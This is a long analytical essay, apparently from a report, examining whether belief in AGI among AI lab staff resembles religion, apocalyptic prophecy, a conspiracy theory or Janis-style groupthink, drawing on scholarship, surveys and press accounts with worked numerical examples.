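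Functional definitions of religion include almost anything people care about a lot, such as nationalism, Marxism and, for some families, football. A critic who shows that AGI belief works like a religion in this sense has mostly shown that believers take it very seriously, which they would readily admit.

Under a definition that Melford Spiro, another anthropologist, proposed in 1966, AGI belief comes closer to counting as a religion. He required superhuman beings, which need not be supernatural, and a superintelligence would be superhuman by definition. But he also required people to interact with those beings in ways set by their culture, such as prayer or sacrifice. Most AGI believers are trying to build a superintelligence, or to stop somebody else from building one, rather than to please it.

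In one exceptional case, Anthony Levandowski, a former Google and Uber engineer, filed papers in California in 2017 for an actual church, Way of the Future, which would develop and worship an AI he called "the Godhead". The church has since dissolved, but *Why the ideology of AI looks so much like religion* (2026), published by the Catholic outlet Aleteia, argues that the impulse behind it survives. The article draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks that modern people have sealed themselves off from any meaning outside themselves but still long for it. On this view, the longing finds a new outlet in AI, with the singularity as the rapture and the uploaded mind as the resurrection. However, the argument assumes that everybody has this longing and that it never goes away. That assumption would put religion behind every strong secular hope, so the argument can't show that AGI belief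 is special.

Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the religious reading in a 2026 essay for The Free Press. She wrote that AI researchers "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties about how powerful the technology might become, and that nobody she has met thinks it will be divine. Most of her colleagues are lapsed or were never religious, and she thinks they get their meaning from absorbing work, as people always have. Balwit has an interest in making her industry look reasonable, and she can only speak for people she knows. A news report excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2026) described researchers who are sure their work will produce something mightier than humanity, which some of them call a God. One of them, Nixon, said that AI would in practice deliver what many religions promise from their deities, but his example was curing diseases. He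 and Balwit's colleagues could agree about what AI will do and disagree only about whether "God" is a good word for it.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has wondered whether much of the enthusiasm for AGI is "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture", as Christianity Today quoted him. But Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) cites reports that ordinary tech workers are turning to Christianity, partly because of questions AI has raised for them. This suggests that AGI belief doesn't meet all the needs that a religion does. The evidence is all anecdotal, though, and could support either side.

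### Noble, Geraci and the "TESCREAL bundle"

The historian David Noble made the most sweeping scholarly case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He made the historical claim that Western technology and the Christian hope of redemption developed together. His account starts in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena gave the practical arts a part in restoring the likeness to God that humanity lost in Eden. It continues through Francis Bacon, who hoped that science would recover Adam's dominion over nature, and ends with nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. Noble's main evidence is what inventors and their admirers wrote about their purposes. The weakness of this evidence is that nearly everyone who could write in medieval Europe was Christian, so they gave Christian reasons for almost any activity. AI workers in San Francisco, who are mostly not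 religious, could have inherited the hope of redemption without the faith, but a resemblance alone doesn't prove that they did.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In both he found authors who divide the world into good and bad, feel trapped on the bad side, and expect a new world where they will live in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the bad side is slow, mortal biology, and the purified body is a mind copied into a machine. The comparison fits these two writers well, but the books Geraci relied on mostly date from the 1980s and 1990s, before any frontier lab existed. People at the labs are now persuaded by arguments about scaling and automated research,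 which someone can fully accept without wanting their mind copied into a machine.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tried to connect that older literature to the companies. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism all look forward to people using technology to transcend biology. Rationalism is an online movement devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism applies calculation to charity, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. In their full argument, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and Torres held that the seven movements share people, ideas and roots in eugenics, and that together they drive the race to AGI. They also argued, on engineering rather than religious grounds, that nobody can properly establish the safety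 of a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose and such a system has none. They did not accept that "alignment", making AI systems act on human values, would fix this. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) summarises their objection that the values would be those of Silicon Valley engineers.

There is decent evidence that rationalism and effective altruism influenced AI labs. Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who founded the rationalist forum LessWrong, with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, and some of its early money came from the same circles. Torres goes further and calls the whole bundle of ideologies a "secular religion", according to Religion News Service's *Is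 a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

Critics told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL bundle is incoherent. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called it "highly polemical" and said it ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objected to being grouped with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Brennan said Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. The TESCREAL argument seems most useful for tracing who read whom and who funded whom. It is much less useful for working out what any given employee believes now, since an engineer who joined a lab after looking at a scaling chart may hold none of the seven views.

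### The chant, the effigy and the bunker

The journalist Karen Hao gathered the most vivid evidence. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025). Much of its religious material concerns Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Sutskever led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI" at the 2022 holiday party, and that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire at a leadership retreat.

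In 2023 Sutskever told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that entering it would be optional. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Intelligibberish (2026) repeated the remark and commented that it was not a metaphor.

This is good evidence that OpenAI was an odd place to work, but weaker evidence of religion. The rapture remark is one person's account of what other people believed. Sutskever's reason for the bunker, according to Fortune, was that governments everywhere would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger. That may be wrong, but it is a prediction about governments. The effigy was likely modeled on Burning Man, a festival that started on a San Francisco beach in 1986 and ends with the burning of a giant wooden figure. Chanting at work isn't necessarily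 religious either, since Walmart has had its staff do a company cheer for decades.

Durkheim would still have seen some resemblance to religion in the ceremony. A group of leaders gathered around a fire to destroy an image of what they most feared, and this presumably reminded them of what they owed each other, which is one of the main things rituals do. But the reports mostly concern one company and one man, who left it in 2024.

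Critics also like to quote a 2013 blog post by Altman. In it he repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft, that "the most successful people create religions", and added that the best founders want to create something close to a religion and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Altman wrote the post more than two years before OpenAI existed, and he was talking about start-ups in general. It shows that he understood early how useful a sense of mission is to a founder, but not that he thinks of AGI as sacred or that he invented the belief to get followers.

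### Salvation and apocalypse

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) identifies six steps that religious stories about the end of the world often follow: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot matches these steps to a story about AI in which people have weak and mortal bodies, superintelligence is coming, jobs vanish, the machine may turn on humanity, a researcher solves alignment, and abundance follows.

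AGI belief fits the pattern well, but the pattern is loose enough to fit things that have nothing to do with religion. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. The eradication of smallpox, which really happened, also fits, with a diseased world, warnings, epidemics, a vaccine and a happy ending.

The promises of AGI believers support the comparison to salvation better than the shape of their story does. Amodei hopes that AI will speed up medicine so much that most people alive today could live as long as they want. Churches have traditionally made that sort of promise. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, that warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside him at the presentation. But Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*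 (2026), which describes the event, also quotes Amodei's caveat that such long lives may not be biologically possible, a kind of caveat that promises of heaven rarely carry.

Torres thinks optimists and pessimists belong to the same faith and differ only in their eschatology, or beliefs about the end of the world. Philip Ball similarly wrote in Prospect that the line between boosters and doomers is less clear than it looks, since both proclaim how awesome the technology is. Both groups do agree about its power, but the religious comparison fits the optimists much better. As Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out, the Christian movements that awaited the end of the world expected it to bring a permanent utopia, not destruction. Optimists who expect an end to disease and scarcity make a similar promise. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects that if anyone builds a superintelligence,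 everyone will die, whatever they believed, with no last judgment to separate the good from the bad.

The pessimists also behave differently from people who think the end of the world is God's plan, who don't usually campaign for legislation to prevent it. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Yudkowsky condemned violence and insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Even so, the pessimists also hope for a kind of paradise. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, quotes Yudkowsky on the perfect health and immortality that await if people get AI right. Many people who are AGI-pilled only in the modest sense of expecting AI to be a very big deal have no particular view of paradise or extinction, so the comparison with religion hardly applies to them.

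Some of the religious language is just insults. Andreessen called the safety camp an "apocalypse cult" after the attack. On a podcast where he was promoting Meta's own AI, Mark Zuckerberg said people in the industry talk as if they were "creating God or something," according to Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. A count of how often people in Silicon Valley mention God would therefore include many insults between rivals.

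Even where AGI belief does resemble religion, the resemblance doesn't show whether the belief is true. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings less of a concern for policy, but this doesn't follow, because a warning can appeal to ancient fears and still be correct. Becker thinks the AI visionaries are badly wrong but allows that their ideas aren't inherently stupid. Farrell draws a comparison with the sociologist Max Weber's argument that the Calvinists' fear of damnation helped to build modern capitalism, an effect that didn't depend on whether their theology was true.

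A better version of Thelot's argument starts from the record. Wikipedia lists more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, all wrong so far, so the next one should get a low starting probability. But most of those predictions came from scripture or revelation, which makes them a poor guide to forecasts based on measured trends. The list also has a selection problem, because nobody would have been left to add a correct prediction of extinction. Palladium compares AI with closer cases, including the fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion, and says that each prediction still needs judging on its own reasoning. That seems right, because the long record of false alarms is a reason to ask for good evidence but can't be used to predict what that evidence will show.

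### Conversion and heresy

The phrase "AGI-pilled" implies a conversion, since it comes from the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people see reality. Torres has twice been through something like a conversion. They grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about the future alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. They now call themself an "ardent apostate". Theirs is the clearest recorded case of someone replacing a lost faith with these ideas. But a person with that history may also be unusually quick to see religion in other people's beliefs, and most of Balwit's colleagues seem never to have had much faith to replace.

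In a Washington Post essay, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) quotes a text Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager that calls the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky later concluded that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Shullenberger argues more broadly that AI turned an industry that used to supply means into one concerned with ultimate ends, which is Tillich's definition almost word for word. The teenage text supports this claim well, but the labs' products don't, because companies mostly pay for help with programming and office work, which are clearly means.

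Shullenberger also compares the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to feuds between splinter sects. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, describes the arguments between accelerationists and safety advocates similarly. Brennan partly agrees, and told Religion News Service that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

However, heresy in the full sense requires an authority that can define correct belief and punish departures from it, and the wider AGI world has none. Brennan describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Their willingness to socialize suggests that these disagreements, though sincere, carry few penalties.

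The case that most resembles religion is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. It supposes that a future AI might torment anyone who had known it was possible and failed to help create it. Farrell treats this as a version of damnation, and the resemblance is obvious. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years. This looks a lot like suppressing a heresy, although he did it because he thought it reckless to spread that type of idea, and he said he didn't believe the argument. The basilisk became famous mainly because outsiders found it funny. Hardly anybody believes in the threat, so it can't do much to control how people behave.

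### Conspiracy theory or cult?

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, also compared AGI belief to a conspiracy theory. He wrote that a conspiracy theory needs a story flexible enough to survive when events go against it, a better future that depends on believers uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of the world. He thought AGI had just about all of these, though he granted that it wasn't exactly a conspiracy theory and that the field's results were often astonishing.

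He based the point about hidden truths partly on his own experience. When researchers took AGI for granted in conversation, he felt that they knew something he didn't, but none of them could tell him what it was. He also cited *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, as an example of the attitude that people either see what is coming or don't. That is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner. The title flatters the reader, but much of the essay extrapolates computing power and algorithmic progress, using numbers that anyone can check or dispute. OpenAI also published the scaling laws, so those were never hidden either.

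AGI belief also differs from a conspiracy theory in that it involves no secret plot. Heaven noticed this and suggested, half seriously, that the AI companies might be the secret powers behind the scenes, since they profit most from the belief. But those companies announce their plans publicly. His comparison is strongest on the belief's flexibility. Ben Goertzel, who edited the 2007 book on AGI, doubts that language models will reach AGI but told MIT Technology Review why he couldn't rule it out: "You can't prove it's not true." His caution was reasonable, but Heaven was worried precisely because nobody can disprove such a claim.

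Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, preferred the word "cult". By her account, its members expect AI to become sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful, hope to upload their minds and merge with it, and look forward to "posthumans" replacing ordinary people. Some transhumanists believe all this, but Maréchal attributes this most extreme version of the belief to "Big Tech" as a whole. None of the leading definitions of AGI requires sentience or omniscience, and the Anthropic staff who expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were not saying that they want to be replaced.

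Her essay is more convincing about power. She writes that she used to dismiss these ideas as too silly to argue with, but changed her mind when people who held them gained control over enormous investments and public institutions. That power is a good reason to pay attention to their beliefs, but it would be just as good a reason if the beliefs were ordinary.

### What happens when the date passes?

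The charge that believers resist disproof is the most serious, because it concerns whether they respond to evidence at all. The classic study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who sent observers into a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago. Martin predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the most committed members believed more firmly and began seeking converts for the first time. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

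Thomas Kelly's 2025 article *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* draws on newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the flood date and fell apart soon afterwards, and that Martin herself recanted. The observers also interfered by faking psychic messages, and one of them, Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the most famous evidence that failed prophecy strengthens belief is worthless, including as an argument against AGI believers.

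Other evidence supports the theory of cognitive dissonance, and some groups do survive a failed prophecy. The followers of William Miller, a farmer from upstate New York, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Most drifted away when he didn't. A minority decided that the date was right but the event had taken place unseen in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group. After a prophecy fails, believers can give up, set a new date, or decide that it has already come true.

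After GPT-5 disappointed many AGI believers in the summer of 2025, Heaven thought he saw them set later dates for AGI without questioning whether it was coming at all. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told MIT Technology Review that he saw parallels with People Unlimited, an Arizona group he had studied whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

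But changing a forecast after bad news is also what a sensible forecaster does. What matters is whether confidence falls as well. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that current methods will produce AGI within ten years, spread evenly over those years, and a 50% chance that they never will. After five years without AGI, half of the first 50% has been used up, so the chance that current methods will ever get there should be

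0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3

A believer who postpones the date by five years and still gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then has ignored the evidence, unless other developments have raised the probability. In AI they usually have, because models have kept improving, and in mathematics and programming they have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later at the end of 2025 and much earlier in November 2026, whereas the members of People Unlimited had no comparable way to be wrong in both directions.

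David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told MIT Technology Review that the charge of faith is backwards because the sceptics are denying the obvious. He has a point about sceptics who find a new reason for doubt each time a model passes their last test. But "obvious" is too strong when experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and it sounds much like the attitude Heaven was criticising.

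AGI believers may be more tempted by the Adventist solution of declaring that a prophecy has come true in a way that is hard to see from outside. A company's president can do this by saying that AGI has arrived while most people's jobs carry on as before. Unlike the Adventists, though, AGI believers can point to visible results in Astra's test scores.

Festinger and his co-authors required a prophecy to be specific enough for events to refute it plainly, and that condition is still useful even if their study isn't. Some AGI claims meet it. If no AI can replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about something it called likely. But the promise that superintelligence will one day end disease and death has no date, so believers can hold on to it indefinitely.

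## Is the agreement inside the labs groupthink?

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why able, experienced advisers had backed disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives. This is narrower than the way people often use "groupthink", for any opinion that is common in one place. By Janis's definition, the fact that nearly everyone at a frontier lab expects AGI doesn't by itself show groupthink, any more than astronomers' shared belief in black holes does. Whether the charge is right depends on how people at the labs came to agree and how they treat evidence against the belief.

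### Janis's model

Janis's explanation starts with a cohesive group, whose members like each other and want to stay in it. He thought cohesion became dangerous when the organisation also had structural faults: little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no set procedure for comparing options, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress makes things worse, especially when the group faces an outside threat and sees no better answer than the leader's. So does anything that has lowered the members' confidence, such as a recent failure, a very hard decision or a moral dilemma.

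Under these conditions, members start seeking agreement for its own sake. Janis described eight symptoms of this, which the economist Roland Bénabou lists in *Groupthink* (2013): an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalisation, belief in the group's inherent morality, stereotyped views of outsiders, direct pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group.

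Janis also predicted seven failures in the decisions that follow. The group considers few alternatives and doesn't think through its objectives. It neglects the risks of its preferred choice and never reconsiders options it rejected early. It looks for little information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans.

Later research has supported only parts of Janis's theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers had teams of students work on a school crisis and found that teams with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. Cohesion made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded historical accounts of government decisions and similarly found that structural and procedural faults predicted the search for agreement, while cohesion and outside threats did not. Using records that became public after Janis wrote,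 Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that domestic politics explained Kennedy's and Johnson's choices better than group dynamics did. Janis had also picked most of his cases because they ended badly, which makes it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in hindsight.

Cohesion has been a poor predictor of groupthink, so the labs' leaders and procedures deserve more attention than their most conspicuous feature, a close community of researchers who share parties and group chats. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that extremely powerful AI is close. An employee who doubts this is disagreeing with the boss about why the company exists.

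### The eight symptoms at the labs

The illusion of invulnerability fits worst, because Janis's advisers underestimated the danger of their plan, while some lab staff publicly warn about the danger of their work. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both men kept working at companies that build the technology, though, so they may privately have some confidence that things will work out.

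Collective rationalisation is harder to judge. People at the labs commonly argue that if one company stopped, less careful ones would carry on. This would work well as a rationalisation, since any lab can use it at any time to excuse almost anything, but it may also be true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

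In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. People who only wanted an excuse to continue would have little reason to ask for tools that would remove it. The signatories had no contingency plan, which is the last of Janis's decision failures, but they recognized that one was missing. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the statement said outright that the world lacks the means to pace development.

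The symptom of groupthink that best fits the labs is belief in the group's own morality. Fortune (2026) described the theory behind the race to be first, which is that no rival would act as responsibly, so one's own company has the best chance of building the technology safely. If the staff of four companies all believe this of their employers, at least three of the four groups are wrong. Nobody seems to have polled them, though, and one lab could be more careful than the others.

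China is the obvious candidate for a stereotyped outsider. Nolan mentions a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, but the few researchers with experience of China interviewed by Field and colleagues reported much less interest in AGI there. Washington gets similar treatment. The sympathetic reviewer in American Affairs called the political elite largely oblivious and complained that officials lump AI in with crypto and social media, though that may be a fair description of many officials. Rival labs seem to stereotype each other less, since their staff signed the same statement despite what one observer called "many bitter rivalries".

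Until May 2024, OpenAI put direct pressure on dissenters by asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. That pressure applied to people who were leaving and to what they said to outsiders. There is less evidence on whether current colleagues pressure each other. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Hubinger and another current employee backed parts of the warning under their own names.

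Mindguards, members who shield a group from information that challenges its views, are almost impossible to spot from outside. Anthropic did let METR's researchers in to study its research speed, which a mindguard would be unlikely to allow. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for the public, but its leaders could still see it.

Anecdotes can't settle whether the labs show self-censorship or the illusion of unanimity. Both are gaps between what people think privately and what they or their colleagues believe the group thinks, so finding out requires asking them.

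A group that is right will also show some of the symptoms of groupthink: its members will think that outsiders are missing something, lose patience with old objections and feel good about their work. Counting symptoms therefore can't show whether the agreement inside the labs is groupthink.

### Four ways to end up agreeing

Pressure to conform is the explanation closest to Janis's idea of groupthink. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put students in a room with actors and asked everyone to say which of several lines matched another in length. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, the students went along with them about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Most had known the right answer and hadn't wanted to stand out.

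People also copy each other for a more sensible reason, which is that other people's judgements contain information. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can go wrong in what they called an information cascade. Suppose that researchers announce in turn whether they think AGI is near, and that each has a private hunch with a 70% chance of being right. If the first two say the same thing, the third should ignore a contrary hunch, since it is outvoted two to one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the group ends up locked into the wrong answer is

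0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

If a hundred people voted independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. In the cascade a hundred people also agree, but their agreement reflects only two people's information, and this can happen even when everyone is rational and unafraid.

People in AI safety know about the problem. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who spoke to researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, asked them to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and not to defer to others. This request suggests that deference was not rare in the field.

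The other two explanations are sorting, in which people who already believe in AGI go to work at AGI companies, and shared evidence, in which anyone who saw what the staff see would agree with them. Different observations would support each of the four explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to conform | Staff give different answers anonymously than in front of colleagues | No published comparison from a frontier lab |
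| Cascade | Forecasts vary widely when people make them alone, and bunch together once people see each other's | No controlled test. Several well-known forecasters moved together after one METR report |
| Sorting | New recruits believe as strongly on their first day as veterans do | No published before-and-after data. Former lab staff had mixed views in Field and colleagues' interviews |
| Shared evidence | Sceptical outsiders who see the same material come round, and insiders lose confidence when results disappoint | METR's investigators found a large speed-up at Anthropic. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 |

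Of the explanations in this table, shared evidence has the most support, but not by much. METR's staff belong to the same small community as the people they were studying, so their visit didn't test how sceptics would react. A group that revises its forecasts in both directions may be following the latest opinion of people it respects rather than new evidence. More than one explanation can also be true. Good evidence might persuade twenty people, who then hire two hundred others who already agree with them, and those new hires might find it awkward to raise doubts.

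### A separate intellectual world

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge, in the journal First Monday. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four of its practices: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, writing research papers and running prize competitions. They concluded that these practices reinforce one another, so that people learn what to read and which problems matter in the same places that they are recruited.

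Ahmed gave more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022, when the community was fairly small, by looking at the Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire later convicted of fraud. Many members of the community had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and some had studied philosophy. They had read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on each other's work very quickly, because they thought the matter was urgent. Ahmed put the community's funding at hundreds of millions of dollars.

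Two of Janis's structural faults, insulation and similar backgrounds, are easy to recognise in this description. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. But the paper by Ahmed and her colleagues is a qualitative study, which can show how a belief might spread without good checks but not how many people hold it or whether their reasons are bad. Ahmed is also a firm critic of the community. Most new fields also start with a handful of books and friends who read each other's drafts.

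One of the four practices counts against the charge of groupthink. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates about AI. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed before the fund could pay, and another funder, Open Philanthropy, ran a smaller version the next year. Janis recommended appointing devil's advocates, and the prizes encouraged people to take that role. However, the judges belonged to the community, so a sceptic had to persuade believers to win.

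*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked participants to rate statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5. On "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", AI safety researchers averaged 1.86, while the other groups averaged around 3. This is a big gap between people who read many of the same papers. Self-selection probably explains much of it, because someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to choose a career in making it safe.

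### What researchers think their colleagues think

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest measurement of an illusion about consensus, and it predates ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, the team asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements. The researchers then guessed what share of the field would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the analysis used only the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that standard.

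The largest error was about scaling. Only 17% of respondents agreed that bigger versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, nearly three times the actual share.

Part of that gap may be an artefact of random guessing. Respondents with no idea would pick a band at random, and such picks average 50%, close to the 47% that Michael and colleagues found. They also reported that the guesses varied a lot. But random guessing can't explain the answers to questions about the opposite view. About half of the respondents thought that language technology would need explicit linguistic structure, or built-in assumptions designed by experts, to solve some important problems. Random guesses would have averaged close to the true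 figures, but the actual guesses were well below them. Researchers did overestimate the field's support for scaling and underestimate its support for linguistics.

Respondents judged each other's views on AGI well. About 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 57% that recent work was a significant step towards it. They also guessed that their peers would be split nearly evenly, so they knew the subject was controversial. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

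Nearly three quarters of the respondents were academics, many had found the survey through Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States. The result dates from a time when believers in scaling were a minority but seemed like half the field. It isn't evidence of who was right, and scaling has since worked much better than most of the other 83% would have expected.

The likely cause was that a few people talked much more than the rest. Researchers who surveyed the wider field later made the same complaint, writing that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views (reported in Tech Brew, 2025).

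Newer studies of this kind exist, but none covers the staff of frontier labs. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, questioned about 125 researchers who work on making AI follow human intentions. These researchers mostly didn't think that making AI safer and making it more capable were mutually exclusive, but they predicted that their community would think so. They also overestimated how much their colleagues valued intelligence compared with qualities such as work ethic. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by contrast, experts were good at guessing their peers' answers when asked what share of the public would believe in conscious machines ten years after the first one existed. AI research and policy experts put their peers' median answer at 53.9% on average. It was 57.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Few people had strong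 public positions on that number, so there was no vocal group to mislead the experts about what their peers thought.

Researchers can also overestimate how much they agree because they use the same term and assume they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusion of consensus" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Definitions of AGI differ so much that some of the agreement at the labs could be of this kind, and it would probably shrink if people had to write down what they meant.

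### Bénabou's model: why denial spreads

The cascade model assumes that people have different information and want the truth, whereas in Bénabou's model of groupthink everyone sees the same news and some would rather ignore it.

In his model, each member of a group decides whether to keep working on a shared project (e = 1), at a personal cost c, or to stop (e = 0). Later, each of them receives

θ × [αe + (1 − α)ē]

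Here ē is the average effort of the others, and θ is the value of the project, which can be high or low. A share α of each person's outcome depends on their own work, and the remaining 1 − α depends on the work of others. In the meantime they also feel hope or dread about what is coming, and s measures how much that feeling matters to them. When bad news about θ arrives, each person can accept it and live with dread, or explain it away, which keeps them hopeful but leads to wasted or harmful work.

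The following numbers are invented for illustration. A project is worth +20 if things are going well and −20 if they are not, so in the bad case the work does damage. Only 10% of each person's result depends on their own effort (α = 0.1), and the effort of working counts as −1. Feelings about the future count a tenth as much as the future itself (s = 0.1). The bad news has just come in. For simplicity, a person in denial fully believes that things are going well.

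| | Everyone else accepts the news and stops | Everyone else denies it and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −19.8 |
| Deny it and carry on | −1 | −19 |

If the others stop, a person does better to face facts and stop too, which gives 0. A person in denial loses 1 from the effort of working, gains 2 from false hope (a tenth of the 20 they expect) and later loses 2 from the damage they do, for a total of −1.

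If the others carry on, a realist who stops still loses 18 because of them, and another 1.8 from dreading it in advance, for a total of −19.8. A person in denial gives up 1, gains 2 from the same false hope and ends up losing 20, for a total of −19. Denial is now slightly better, because the others' denial has made the truth so unpleasant. Everyone ends up at −19 when they could all have had 0, and no one person can fix this by being sensible.

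This result depends on the bad outcome being a loss. If the bad news had meant a small gain of 5 instead of a loss of 20, other people's optimism would have helped and made the truth easier to bear. The advantage of denial would then have fallen from 1.5 to 1.05 when the others were also in denial. Bénabou calls this case group morale, and it explains why overconfidence can be good for a sports team or a young company.

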